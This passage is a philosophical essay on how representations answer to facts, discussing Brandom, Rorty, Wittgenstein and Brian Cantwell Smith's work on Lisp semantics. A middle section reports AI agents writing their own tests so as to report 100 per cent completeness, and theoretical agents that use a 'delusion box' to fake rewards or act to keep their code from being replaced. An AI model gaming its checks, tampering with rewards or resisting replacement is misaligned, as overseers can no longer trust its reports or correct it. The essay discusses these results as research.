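Philosophers who start from what people do with words have a different difficulty. If assertions are moves in a social practice, as chess moves are, it seems that a community cannot be wrong about the things it agrees on. A chess move is legal because players accept it as legal, and it would be odd to suggest that all chess players have always been wrong about how the bishop moves.

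Robert Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* describes assertion as part of a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that a swatch is red commits herself to that claim and must also accept that the swatch is coloured, and others may ask what entitles her to the claim. A parrot could make the same noise without committing itself to anything. The players keep score by tracking what each has committed herself to and which of those commitments she is entitled to.

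Two claims are incompatible, in Brandom's sense, if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "the swatch is red" and "the swatch is green". Brandom uses incompatibility to define a kind of entailment, in which one claim entails another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. So "the swatch is vermilion" entails "the swatch is red", because whatever rules out the swatch's being red also rules out its being vermilion.

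He uses this machinery on a pair of sentences that had troubled earlier theories:

- The swatch is red.
- I can now properly assert that the swatch is red.

Whenever a speaker may properly assert the first, she may properly assert the second. A theory that equates meaning with the conditions for proper assertion would therefore have to give them the same meaning. But they are incompatible with different things. If rational beings had never evolved, nobody could properly assert anything, yet the swatch might still have been red. If there were no swatch, but something were stimulating the speaker's optic nerve just as a red swatch would, the first claim would be false while the second might hold. Brandom thus distinguishes the two claims without using the idea of truth.

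He says the same method separates ordinary claims from all claims about who is committed or entitled to what, so we can apply it to the whole community instead of a single speaker. Everyone might be committed, with good reasons, to the swatch's being red, and it might still not be red. The claim that it is red is therefore not about the community's opinion.

Brandom's scorekeepers can also describe a belief in two ways. Suppose an auditor has seen the payroll contract and the clerk has not. The auditor can report that the clerk thinks the salary is 5,000. She can also say, of a salary that is in fact 4,000, that the clerk takes it to be 5,000. The second report relies on her own view of the facts. Every scorekeeper makes such reports from their own point of view, and a third person may find that the auditor is wrong too.

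Brandom's account explains how a community can understand the possibility that everyone is mistaken, but it is less clear that it explains the standard by which they would be mistaken. Suppose everyone believes that no whale can be a mammal. That is a mistake about which claims are incompatible, and Brandom builds his account out of incompatibilities. He replies to this sort of worry by separating what people take to follow from what really follows, and he thinks that people are always trying to improve their grasp of concepts that already bind them. But on his account, a scorekeeper always draws that distinction, so if all the scorekeepers share the mistake about whales, none of them will record it.

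Jürgen Habermas doubted whether Brandom had earned a strong enough notion of objectivity. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), Brandom granted that there was plenty of room for dispute but replied that Habermas had the order of explanation backwards. Brandom wants to explain what people are doing when they grant things a "limited authority" over the correctness of what they say, rather than use facts to explain why claims can be right or wrong. Apart from facts about human doings, the facts do not depend on anyone granting them anything, and he notes that it was already a fact before there were any speakers that nobody was speaking.

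So Brandom can say that facts about whales make everyone wrong. He tries to explain how whales came to matter to the correctness of human remarks, and he thinks the social structure of commitments and entitlements is enough to explain this. David Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, argues that Brandom's project can escape the usual charges of circularity or of reducing norms to something else, but only if one corrects Brandom's own description of it, so the matter seems quite unsettled.

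Smith accepts that meaning depends on use, but he would object to leaving things out of the practice. Discussing Wittgenstein, he points out that bricklayers who call to each other for bricks and mortar are using the bricks and mortar as well as the words, so a practice of that kind involves things in the world from the start. Brandom can accept much of this. He includes seeing and acting in the roles that give words their content, and he thinks a theory confined to relations between sentences is plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts. Rapaport, by contrast, counts only the internal effects of seeing a brick. Smith and Brandom still disagree over Brandom's claim that the social structure is sufficient by itself.

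Social accounts also set a demanding test for machines. In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, David Schlangen (2022) describes a captioning program that conforms to a norm by printing "tiger" for pictures of tigers. He contrasts it with a speaker who can defend calling an animal a tiger rather than a leopard by pointing to its stripes, or dispute the norm itself.

### Rorty and the better audience

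Richard Rorty, who taught Brandom, wanted to give up the idea that beliefs answer to the world. In *Antirepresentationalism Before and After Rorty*, the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith (2022) describes this idea as part of an ancient picture of knowledge, in which beliefs correspond, accurately or not, to features that an external world has by itself. The picture suggests that we could compare our beliefs with the world, but Rorty thought we never could, because we would have to step outside our own minds and language to do it. Like William James, he refused to contrast the world with "what the world is known as". Thinkers in the tradition that Herrnstein Smith traces from James and John Dewey ask instead how well a belief helps people cope with their circumstances.

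In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty says that the world can cause us to hold beliefs once we have a language, but he thinks only other people can give us reasons for them. An explosion in a laboratory may lead chemists to abandon a theory, but only other chemists can argue that the explosion counts against it. When people say that a well-supported belief might still be false, Rorty takes them to be warning that a better-informed audience might one day reject it. He can therefore allow that a whole community may be wrong, in the sense that a later and better one would correct it.

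Suppose a town's database lists a bridge as safe for ten tonnes. Every engineer has excellent reasons to agree, but the bridge has a hidden crack and would fail at eight. Nobody drives a heavy lorry across it before a flood carries it away. The record was wrong, although no later audience ever rejected it.

Rorty could appeal to a better audience that would have rejected the claim, had there been one, but then we need to know what would have made it better. If it is better because it knows about the crack, the standard is again the condition of the bridge. If it is merely larger or more confident, it may also be wrong. Brandom uses a similar argument against theories that equate truth with what people could properly assert under ideal conditions. He thinks any description of those conditions will either assume the notion of truth or be trivial. Rorty might answer that "better" means only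 better by our present standards, but our present standards for engineers include finding cracks in bridges.

For Brian Cantwell Smith, the bridge had authority over the record throughout. Rapaport can accept that the record was wrong, but he denies that this affected what it meant to the system, and so denies outright that meaning needs deference. Chomsky makes a similar denial about words, though he allows that people can use them to talk about a bridge and be wrong about its strength. Rorty gives authority to other speakers instead of the bridge, which replaces deference to the world with deference to a present or future community. Brandom also starts with the community, but he has it give authority to things like bridges, so that a crack nobody has found can make all the community's engineers wrong.

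## How far the subject matter must lie beyond the system's control

A town that finds its bridge too weak for the ten tonnes in the database can lower the figure, or it can strengthen the bridge. If it strengthens the bridge, the old figure becomes true. So a bridge can have authority over a record even though the people who keep the record can rebuild the bridge. It is natural to say that a representation must answer to something it does not control, but "does not control" can mean at least three things:

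- The system cannot causally affect the subject matter, as nobody can affect the number seven.
- The system's representing something as so does not make it so.
- The system does not set the standard by which its states count as right or wrong.

Deference requires only the second kind of independence and a weak form of the third. Smith's examples suggest that it requires the first kind, but this is because he writes mostly about things beyond a machine's causal reach.

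### Changing the thing one measures

A thermostat reads 17 degrees and switches on the boiler. An hour later the room is at 20, partly because of that reading. But whether the reading was correct depends on the room's temperature when the thermostat took it. If the sensor hung in a draught and the room was at 19, heating the room afterwards does not make the earlier reading correct.

A program that represents its own memory has even more power over its subject. Smith's 3-LISP allowed programs of this kind, which he calls reflective. Suppose a reflective program counts its free memory cells, finds 100, and writes that number in one of them. Now only 99 are free, so recording the number has made it false. The program controls every cell involved, so it can change the number to 99 or clear another cell to make 100 true. But the count can still be wrong, because writing "100" does not free any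 cells. Smith requires a reflective system to represent itself correctly, and that requirement would rule nothing out if the system's descriptions of itself were automatically true.

Numbers are at the other extreme, since no machine can affect whether thirty-eight is prime. But a pebble can't affect this either, and pebbles are not about numbers. Being unable to affect something is therefore neither necessary nor enough for deferring to it. Printing a numeral in a list of primes does not make its number prime, just as printing a count of free cells does not make the count correct. Even a mathematician who thinks people construct numbers would accept that a slip in long division doesn't change the quotient.

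A belief can help make itself true and still defer to the world. Depositors who believe that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Their belief could still have been false, for instance if the central bank had lent enough money in time. Deference disappears only when representing the fact and the fact itself are the same thing, so that neither could occur without the other.

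### Lists, orders and plans

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the wife wrote "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing her list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word corrects it. Philosophers say the lists differ in direction of fit, because the detective's list has to match what the man buys, while what the man buys has to match his wife's list.

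Only the detective's list defers to the shopping, but the wife's list plainly means something too. This is awkward for the view that every meaningful symbol defers to what it represents. If we stretched "deference" to cover both lists, we could no longer use the word to distinguish cases where the list should be corrected from cases where the shopping should be. It seems better to accept that orders and plans do not defer, and to ask what they share with records. Writing "butter" does not put butter in the basket, so the wife's list, like the detective's, can fail to match what the man buys.

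Orders also depend on other representations that do defer to the world. The man can follow the list only if he can tell butter from margarine, and his belief that the tub in his hand contains butter is true or false because of what is in the tub. Someone who could give orders but had no beliefs that could be false could never find out whether anyone had obeyed the orders.

A thermostat with a dial and a display has both directions of fit. If the room is at 17, a dial set to 20 isn't wrong, and the boiler should heat the room to match it, but a display showing 20 is wrong. A dishonest manufacturer could make the display always agree with the dial by wiring it to the dial and leaving out the sensor.

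### When the record is the fact

Suppose someone plays chess against a computer with no wooden board, and the program stores the position in a table with an entry for each of the sixty-four squares. If the table lists the white bishop on c4, then the bishop is on c4. It makes no sense to ask whether the table lists the wrong square, since the table is the only board there is. The table's state determines the position and does not defer to it.

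A computer at a tournament might use exactly the same table to record a game played on a wooden board. That table would be wrong if the operator had entered c4 when the bishop stood on b5. As with the two payroll records, the bits do not show whether the table records a game played outside the computer.

Other parts of the one-player game still defer. The picture on the screen may show the bishop on the wrong square, and a routine that looks for threats may report that the queen is safe when the bishop is attacking it. Whether these states are correct depends on the table, even though the table is in the same memory and the program can rewrite it. The table is also subject to the rules of chess, so if a bug moves the bishop straight up the board, the program has broken a rule it did not set. But breaking a rule is not the same as misrepresenting something, as the earlier example of patience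 showed. A system can therefore be subject to a standard it does not set without deferring to anything it represents.

The requirement that a representation not make itself true applies to a symbol's uses taken together, not to each use separately. As Descartes pointed out, he could not be mistaken in thinking that he was thinking. "I am thinking" is true whenever anyone thinks it, but it is still meaningful because its words have other uses that can be wrong, as when someone says "he is thinking" about a man who has fallen asleep in his chair. A memory cell that engineers treat as reporting only its own contents has no such uses. Whatever pattern it holds is the pattern it reports, so calling this a report adds nothing to saying that the pattern is there.

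### Choosing the standard

People often set the standard for their own representations and can still be wrong. If a programmer decides that her list of primes is in base eleven, the entry 38 means forty-one. The entry is correct because forty-one is prime, which does not depend on her decision.

Suppose a program prints a numeral first and then chooses the base, taking any base in which the numeral stands for a prime. It can make 38 correct by choosing base eleven, where it means forty-one, and 35 correct by choosing base six, where it means twenty-three. But it cannot make 39 correct, because in any base that has the digit 9, this numeral means three times the base plus nine, which is divisible by three. So even a program that adjusts its standard after every answer can make mistakes, as long as there is something it cannot adjust. If it could also change what "prime" means after every answer,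 no output would count as a mistake.

Ludwig Wittgenstein describes the limiting case in section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man keeps a diary in which he writes "S" on each day that he has a certain sensation. He cannot define "S" in words, so he tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. Later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. His only reason to call it the same sensation is that it seems the same to him. Wittgenstein says that one would like to say "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that this only means we can't talk about "right" here.

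A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that all checking ends with somebody recognising something. Even a person who looks up a train in a timetable has to trust her eyes, so perhaps the man with the diary may trust his memory. This would be a good reply if his only trouble were that he cannot check. The bridge with the hidden crack shows that a record can be wrong when nobody can check it, but there the record was wrong about a crack that existed. On one common reading of Wittgenstein, the man's memory has nothing yet to get wrong, because concentrating on a sensation does not settle which later sensations would count as the same.

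In section 270 Wittgenstein supposes that whenever the man writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has gone up. The man can then use the sensation to tell people that his blood pressure is rising, without looking at the instrument. Whether his remark is correct no longer depends on how things seem to him, because his blood pressure may be steady.

Programs can partly resemble the diary. *Forage V2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that collect items and report how complete their collections are, describes agents that wrote their own tests of completeness in ways that guaranteed a score of at least 100 per cent. For example, an agent might define the total as its own estimate or the number of items it has collected, whichever is larger. Once it has collected more items than it estimated, it will always score 100 per cent. An agent in an earlier version of the system reported 100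 per cent when it had found only 15.9 per cent of what existed.

The agent controlled its score but not how many items there were. If people read the score as the share of existing items that the agent has found, the score is false, and the actual number of items can correct it. The researchers addressed this by having one agent do the work and another test it. In one run the testing agent made its test harder, and the score fell from 100 to 88 per cent before it recovered. *Forage V2* also warns that the testing agent may be satisfied too early with its own criteria, so a second agent does not guarantee that the standard is right.

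### A reading that never changes

A thermostat whose display copies its dial shows how much information a system loses when it fixes its own reading. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at 15, 20 or 25 degrees. In information theory, the uncertainty among three equally likely possibilities is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An accurate display removes all of this uncertainty, so its reading carries about 1.58 bits of information about the room. If the display instead copies a dial set to 20, it shows 20 whatever the room's temperature, so all three temperatures remain equally likely and the reading carries no information about the room.

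But the amount of information a display carries doesn't determine how often it is right. The stuck display carries none, yet it is right a third of the time. Suppose another display has crossed wires and shows 20 when the room is at 15, 25 when it is at 20, and 15 when it is at 25. Anyone who knew about the fault could work out the temperature every time, so the reading carries the full 1.58 bits, but it is always wrong. We can call it wrong only because "20" on a thermostat means 20 degrees, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the numerals mean.

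Controlling the room can also reduce the information to zero. If a perfect heating system keeps the room at exactly 20, a display with a working sensor will always show 20. The reading is always right, but it carries no information because it removes no uncertainty. If the boiler broke down and the room cooled to 15, though, this display would change to 15 and the stuck display would not.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examine theoretical agents that can rewrite their own observations. The agents are modelled on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run such an agent exactly. Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent writes the box's program, which can replace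 any observation before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau consider what four kinds of agent would do with the box. A reinforcement-learning agent maximizes its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations, so it will program the box to give it a reward of 1 for ever. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the reward would be perfect in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once P is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

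A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined in terms of its observations, will make the box show the goal as achieved when this is quicker than achieving it. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next observation, so it will make the box produce easily predicted observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. Its goal is to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about what lies behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems, as Hibbard also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

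The Alignment Forum's entry *delusion box* says that an agent in this position reduces the information its inputs give it about its environment. The agent therefore loses knowledge, but whether it also loses meaning depends on which of its states we consider and what sets the standard for them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. A passenger still miles from home would say the car's record of its position is false, and the record can be false only if it still represents the car's position. By the standard the designers chose, the record has therefore kept its meaning, and the car has lost only its knowledge of where it is.

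The reward is different if we leave out the designers. The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is just the number it receives. When the box sends it a 1, it receives a 1, and by the agent's own measure nothing outside the box can make that number incorrect. Ring and Orseau say that every agent except the knowledge-seeker is interested in some inner value, not in the environment for its own sake. So the reward signal has not lost its meaning for the agent that uses the box, because only the designers took the signal to be about the world.

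The agent can still be wrong about its environment. If it mistakenly concludes that there is a box, its attempts to program one will fail and its rewards will stay low. Ring and Orseau also point out that the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still receive other information from the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to block that information out.

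They then let the environment change the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent now has the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal is survival, because its perfect rewards will stop if something replaces its program. To protect itself, it has to know about real threats, and its beliefs about them can be false. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, since it may need to look for a safe place before it shuts out the world, or else pursue its goal without deceiving itself.

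Suppose an agent did permanently replace all its observations. Like the traffic display in the lead vault, more and more of its beliefs about the outside would gradually become outdated and false. Those beliefs would lose their meaning only if the agent also lost whatever determined what they had to match. It would then be in the same position as the man with the diary.

Hibbard proposes to calculate an agent's utility from its model of the environment instead of from its observations. An agent that values diamonds then has no reason to fake the sight of them if its model represents the sight as fake. But the model may be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Calculating utility from the model gives the agent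 a reason to care how things are, but what the pistol is still doesn't depend on the agent's model.

### Slack between a representation and its object

In *On the Origin of Objects*, Smith argued that a representation must not determine the facts, and must not be driven by them at every moment. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) collects Smith's examples of this partial separation.

One example is Smith's imaginary "super-sunflower". Ordinary sunflowers are popularly believed to turn with the sun, but Smith supposes that they stop when the sun goes behind a redwood tree. Super-sunflowers keep turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute, with no light to guide them. After forty minutes of shade they have turned ten degrees further than the ordinary flowers, so they are facing roughly the right way when the sun comes out. Smith calls this non-effective tracking and regards it as the forerunner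 of semantics.

Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a review of Smith's book, explains that the break in contact makes error possible, because nothing guarantees that the flower's movement will match the sun's. A super-sunflower that turned at a fifth of a degree per minute would be two degrees behind after forty minutes. The flower alone must maintain the alignment, because the sun moves the same way whether or not the flower keeps up.

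Smith describes two imaginary worlds in which representation could not arise. One is a set of interlocking gears that all turn together without slipping. No gear can be out of step with another, so no gear could track another in its absence. The other world contains only particles drifting through a void, with no interactions to connect them. The actual world lies between these extremes. It has what Smith calls "flex or slop", so people can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing monks in Montana.

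The slack between a representation and what it represents also makes the representation useful. A dispatcher's computer can compare a thousand routes in a second because changing a route in memory does not move a lorry. If it did, planning a route would take as long as driving it. A file cache, which keeps a nearby copy of distant data, saves time for the same reason. The copy has to stay similar to the original, but if it had to match at every instant, reading it would take as long as reading the original.

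A thermometer also has slack, between its mercury and the numbers on its scale. It might seem to be a counterexample, because it can give a wrong reading even though the mercury is in constant contact with the air. But the mercury can hardly be at the wrong height, since it expands as far as the heat makes it. The reading is wrong if somebody printed the scale, which does not move with the heat, too low on the glass. The people who made the scale are responsible for matching the numbers to the mercury.

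Toribio's more serious criticism concerns Smith's attempt to explain how the world comes to contain subjects and objects without assuming the distinction from the start. She thinks his terms "s-region" and "o-region" bring the assumption back under other names. This may well defeat his larger project, but the point about slack does not depend on that project. We can take the flower and the sun for granted and still ask what lets one track the other. Smith did not think his simple examples amounted to full representation. According to Keer, he held that representation also needs a much more complicated pattern of gaining and losing contact.

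Another of Smith's examples shows that slack alone does not explain deference. A computer stores a 32-bit word with a six-bit check code that records how many ones the word contains. If there are nineteen, the code is 010011. If a cosmic ray then changes one bit of the word, the count becomes eighteen or twenty, and the mismatch with the code reveals the fault. This works only because the code does not change when the word does. If the computer updated the code after every change, the two would always agree and the code would be useless, like the display that copies the dial.

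But the cosmic ray might have hit the code instead. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether it was the word or the code. Both have to match the word the computer originally stored, and nothing the computer does now can change what that word was. The word and the code can disagree because they are physically separate, but that separation doesn't make the original word the standard for both. It is the standard because people wanted to keep the word as it was.

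## How designers make programs answer to facts the programs cannot reach

A check code reveals a damaged bit even though the computer can no longer read the word it first stored. Logicians solved a harder problem of the same kind by finding rules that depend only on the form of sentences but never lead from true sentences to a false one, whatever the sentences are about.

Smith gives the example of a program that draws conclusions about land and water. It stores one sentence saying that water collects in a region if the region has no outlet, and another saying that a particular region has no outlet. If N stands for "the region has no outlet" and W for "water collects in the region", the derivation takes two lines:

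N → W, N

∴ W

The rule logicians call modus ponens lets anyone who has the formulas A → B and A write down B. A machine can apply the rule by checking that one formula matches what is to the left of the arrow in the other, so it needs no information about water. The rule is safe because logicians define A → B as false exactly when A is true and B is false, so if A → B and A are both true, B must be true as well.

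An interpretation specifies what the symbols stand for, and so determines which formulas are true. Logicians write Γ ⊢ A if the formula A can be derived from the set of premises Γ by the rules, and Γ ⊨ A if A is true on every interpretation that makes all the premises true. A logic is sound if Γ ⊨ A whenever Γ ⊢ A. Each step in a derivation applies a rule, so one can prove soundness by showing that every rule preserves truth. Completeness is the converse, that Γ ⊢ A whenever Γ ⊨ A.

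Soundness guarantees true conclusions only if the premises are true under the chosen interpretation, and people have to supply both. The rules allow N to mean that an engine is cold. If the region is really the side of a mountain, N is false, and the program may conclude that there is a lake on a slope without breaking any rule. Smith contrasts this with a program that starts from true sentences about the region and wrongly concludes that it is a river. Someone has to correct the first error by changing the stored sentences and the second by changing the program. Smith compares the first to a false belief and the second to bad reasoning.

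In *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984), notes for a course he taught on 3-Lisp, Smith says that a proof procedure has no access to what its sentences mean. He adds that the sentences must still have a meaning for the procedure to lack access to it. An aubergine would be hard to treat formally, he says, because although it has a shape, people do not take it to stand for anything.

Soundness is also worthless if the interpretation merely repeats what the rules do. Smith imagines treating each piece of a Meccano set as a symbol that means the positions it can occupy when attached to another piece. A machine that put pieces together at random would then be both sound and complete, because anything it built would be correct by definition. The lake program, by contrast, can be wrong because people decided what "outlet" means by looking at land, not at what the program would do with the word.

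### What an expression designates and what the machine returns

Logic deals with sentences, but programs also work with sums, names and lists, which are neither true nor false. Smith designed his dialects of Lisp partly to extend soundness to them.

In Lisp the operation comes first, so (+ 2 3) is the sum of two and three. The usual description is that the machine evaluates this expression and returns its value. Smith thought the word "value" covered two different things, and his dialect 2-Lisp separated them. The designation of an expression e, written φ(e), is whatever e stands for. The result of processing it, written ψ(e), is the expression that the machine gives back. In 2-Lisp, processing has to preserve designation:

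φ(ψ(e)) = φ(e)

If e is (+ 2 3), then φ(e) is the number five. The machine returns ψ(e), which is the numeral 5. That numeral designates the number five, so φ(ψ(e)) is also five and the equation holds. The result is correct about numbers even though the machine handled only numerals.

A machine that returned (+ 2 3) unchanged would satisfy the equation too, so 2-Lisp also requires the result to be in a standard simple form. Smith makes a similar point about square roots. The phrase "the positive square root of 961" already designates thirty-one, so someone who asks a computer for that root must want a particular expression for it, the numeral 31.

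Standard Lisp does not always satisfy the equation. Programmers use QUOTE to talk about an expression instead of using it, much as English speakers put quotation marks around "Boston" to say that it has six letters. So 3 designates a number and (QUOTE 3) designates a numeral, but standard Lisp returns 3 for both.

| Expression | What it designates | Standard Lisp returns | 2-Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|---|
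| (+ 2 3) | the number five | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | the number three | 3 | 3 |
| (QUOTE 3) | the numeral 3 | 3 | a name for the numeral 3 |
| (+ 2 (QUOTE 3)) | nothing, as a numeral cannot be added to a number | 5 | an error |

Let φ(e) be what an expression e designates, and ψ(e) what Lisp returns when it processes e. When standard Lisp processes 3, it returns an expression with the same designation, so φ(ψ(e)) = φ(e). When it processes (QUOTE 3), it returns the thing designated, the numeral 3, so ψ(e) = φ(e). The first equation then fails, because φ(ψ(e)) is the number three and φ(e) is the numeral. In 1982 Smith concluded that the standard procedure was confused, because it sometimes preserves an expression's designation and sometimes returns what the expression designates.

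The machine can carry out that step only when the thing named is inside it. It can return a numeral, but not a number, a mountain or an employee. A rule that processing should always return what an expression designates would therefore fail for almost everything people want programs to be about. The 2-Lisp rule avoids this limit because it only requires processing to return another name for the same thing.

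Unlike proofs in ordinary logic, programs also change the context that determines what later expressions mean. Smith gives the example (+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A)). The inner part sets the variable A to 2 and then uses it, so the whole expression designates three and the machine returns the numeral 3. But it also leaves A set to 2, which affects what any later expression containing A designates. We therefore cannot work out what every expression designates before considering what the machine does, so Smith's account of Lisp had to specify designation and processing together.

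Smith insisted on distinguishing numbers from numerals because of 3-Lisp, the reflective language he based on 2-Lisp. A reflective program might need to state that the numeral 3 represents the number three. The natural way to write this in Lisp would be (REPRESENTS (QUOTE 3) 3), but standard evaluation turns (QUOTE 3) into 3, and the statement becomes the false claim that 3 represents itself. Few programmers ever confuse a number with a numeral, even without help from the language, but a program that describes its own symbols needs a language that keeps the two separate.

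Smith admits that the languages failed. They were too strict for practical programming, and other computer scientists did not see the point of them. He once asked two programming language theorists, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, to write a mathematical semantics for 2-Lisp. Their version treated numerals and numbers as the same thing, which removed the distinctions he had designed the language to make. He thought highly of both men and called the episode a clash of cultures.

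2-Lisp and 3-Lisp also covered only a small part of what programs are about, namely their own internal structures and mathematical things such as numbers, functions and truth values. Smith planned but never built a 4-Lisp whose data structures would officially stand for people, objects and events outside the machine. The language could at most have restricted what kind of thing a name stood for, and users would have had to specify which thing it was, as they do in logic.

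### Semantics that stops inside the machine

As Smith describes it, blanket mechanism restricts computing theory to what is effective but still allows talk about meaning. A logician would say that a name refers to a person, but in the official semantics of a programming language it refers to the item in memory that the program reaches through the name. A longer expression means whatever the program gets by operating on such items. Smith compares this to projecting meaning onto the wall of a cave, where people see only its shadow. Employees and universities appear in the theory as the records and labels that stand in for them inside the machine.

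His main example is a routine that finds the highest-paid employee of an institution. A programmer writes (highest-paid-employee institution-56), and the program returns the identifier ET0473. Most readers would take institution-56 to stand for a real institution, such as Duke University, and the whole expression to stand for someone who works there. On that reading, the routine is right if ET0473 designates that person, as the 2-Lisp equation requires. On the official account, institution-56 stands for a location or record in memory, and the whole expression stands for the identifier ET0473 or the record stored under it.

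The two accounts differ when the records are incomplete. Suppose the university's basketball coach earns the most, but the athletics department keeps his salary in a separate database. The routine searches the main database and returns the president's identifier. This result is correct under the official semantics, because the president's salary is the largest in that database. It is a mistake under the other account, because the expression designates the coach and the identifier designates the president.

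Smith also asks why, if the name stands for a memory location, programmers don't call it something like "memory-location" with a number after it. The program would run the same, but nobody could maintain it. This shows that programmers need to know what the names stand for in the world. It is weaker evidence that the language's semantics has to specify this, because programmers also need comments, which the machine ignores.

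Arithmetic looks like an exception, since the mathematical theory called denotational semantics assigns the number five, not a numeral, to (+ 2 3). Smith replies that the theorist is using the number to describe the state of the machine, as the engineer in the earlier example used seven to describe a bit mask. If so, the number has to match the machine. In Java's usual 32-bit format, for example, the largest whole number is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. An accurate semantics of Java has to assign that negative number to the sum. The answer is correct if Java's plus sign stands for a kind of addition that wraps round at the limit, but theorists choose that kind of addition to fit what the machine does. Someone counting visitors to a website wants ordinary addition, so if her count passes the limit, her total is wrong.

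Smith finds a plainer case of the same approach in the work of Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He quotes a definition of designation from Newell's paper "Physical Symbol Systems" (1980). X designates Y, relative to a process, if the behaviour of the process depends on Y when the process takes X as input.

Newell's definition fits a memory address well. If a program receives the address 2040 and fetches whatever is stored there, what it does next depends on the contents of that location. The definition fits the payroll record much less well. Once the program has the figure 5,000 as its input, it prints the same payslip whether the contract says 4,000 or 5,000, so by Newell's definition the figure does not designate the salary in the contract. Yet the record is wrong only because it is about that salary. Newell could count the clerk as part of the process, since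 she would normally have typed a different figure if the contract had been different. But then the definition fails when she mistypes the salary, even though the record is still about it.

Smith objects that the definition is also too broad. A fork-lift's behavior when it lifts a crate depends on the crate's weight and on any glue holding it to the shelf, so under the definition the crate would designate its weight and the glue. Newell might exclude fork-lifts by restricting the definition to processes that read symbols, but the definition was supposed to explain what a symbol is. In a later paper, Newell described systems in terms of what they know about the world, which he called the knowledge level. Smith takes this as a sign that the earlier definition had left something out, though Newell may simply have thought that the two descriptions served different purposes.

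### One label for two universities, and two labels for one

The earlier program answered that the two universities labelled MSU are the same, which is not an error under the official semantics. The idea of soundness is more useful for diagnosing the problem. If two records list Ana and Ben as attending MSU, it follows that they attend the same university, provided that "MSU" stands for one university throughout. The rule is sound, but Ana attends Michigan State and Ben attends Montana State, so one of the records is false whichever university the label stands for. Someone has to correct the labels, but the program needs no new rule.

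Smith also considers the reverse mistake, in which one university has two labels. If two students at that university are recorded under different labels, the program wrongly returns "false". This time every record may be true, and the error is in the rule that different labels stand for different universities. Different names can stand for the same thing, as "Cicero" and "Tully" stand for the same man. To justify the rule, the programmer would have to add the premise that no university has more than one label, which is false here.

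Just after John Haugeland submitted his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, he was both the teacher of a course and a registered student in it. Smith imagines a university system that identifies students by student number and teachers by personnel number. If someone checked whether the teacher of the course was also one of its students, the system might well return "no." Another program might count him twice and reserve a room with one chair too many.

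Under the official semantics, both answers about the universities would be correct, because the program compared the labels correctly each time. The programmer could not learn from it that the first mistake is in the data and the second is in an assumption behind the program. Smith proposes that programmers state such assumptions openly, so that they can show a program to be sound given those assumptions. He does not expect this to prevent false assumptions, and he compares such an expectation to requiring that a logic never process a false sentence.

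### Does a theory of languages need to cover universities?

A computer scientist can reply that a theory of programming languages was never meant to do this. Java's designers could not have known which employee would have the identifier ET0473. They had to specify what every Java program does on any machine, whether it handles salaries or chess positions. Someone who writes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, needs this information and has no use for facts about universities. When a payroll program pays people wrongly, computer scientists say that it has a bug or that its specification was wrong, even if it followed the rules of Java. "Semantically correct" means only that the program did what its text means in the language.

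This is a good reply to the charge that computer scientists have made a mistake about the MSU program, but it explains less well why their theory has no place for the universities at all. Logicians also don't know in advance what people will use the names in a logic to stand for. But they define truth relative to an interpretation, which the user supplies later, so they can prove things about every interpretation at once. Smith observes that the standard semantics of programming languages leaves no such interpretation for the user to supply.

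Smith's own work offers computer scientists a compromise. In 1982 he held that the terms in a finance program designate data structures, which in turn designate people and money. If so, the official semantics correctly describes the step from the program to the data, and someone else can study the step from the data to the world. Smith once tried to explain 2-Lisp in these terms to Gordon Plotkin, a theorist of programming languages, by saying that he was interested in the semantics of the semantics of programs. As Smith remembers it, Plotkin nodded and smiled, and nothing came of the conversation.

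By the time of the draft, Smith was less willing to leave the second step to others. He mentions knowledge representation languages and the models used in requirements engineering (the study of what a system is supposed to achieve) as attempts to relate programs to the world. But he finds them too simple, and too coarse to deal with the details of a program's code. He accepts that programmers have managed well enough without a better theory. But he points out that masons also built St Mark's in Venice hundreds of years before Newton's mechanics, and that an engineer today would not be convincing if he said he needed no theory of forces.

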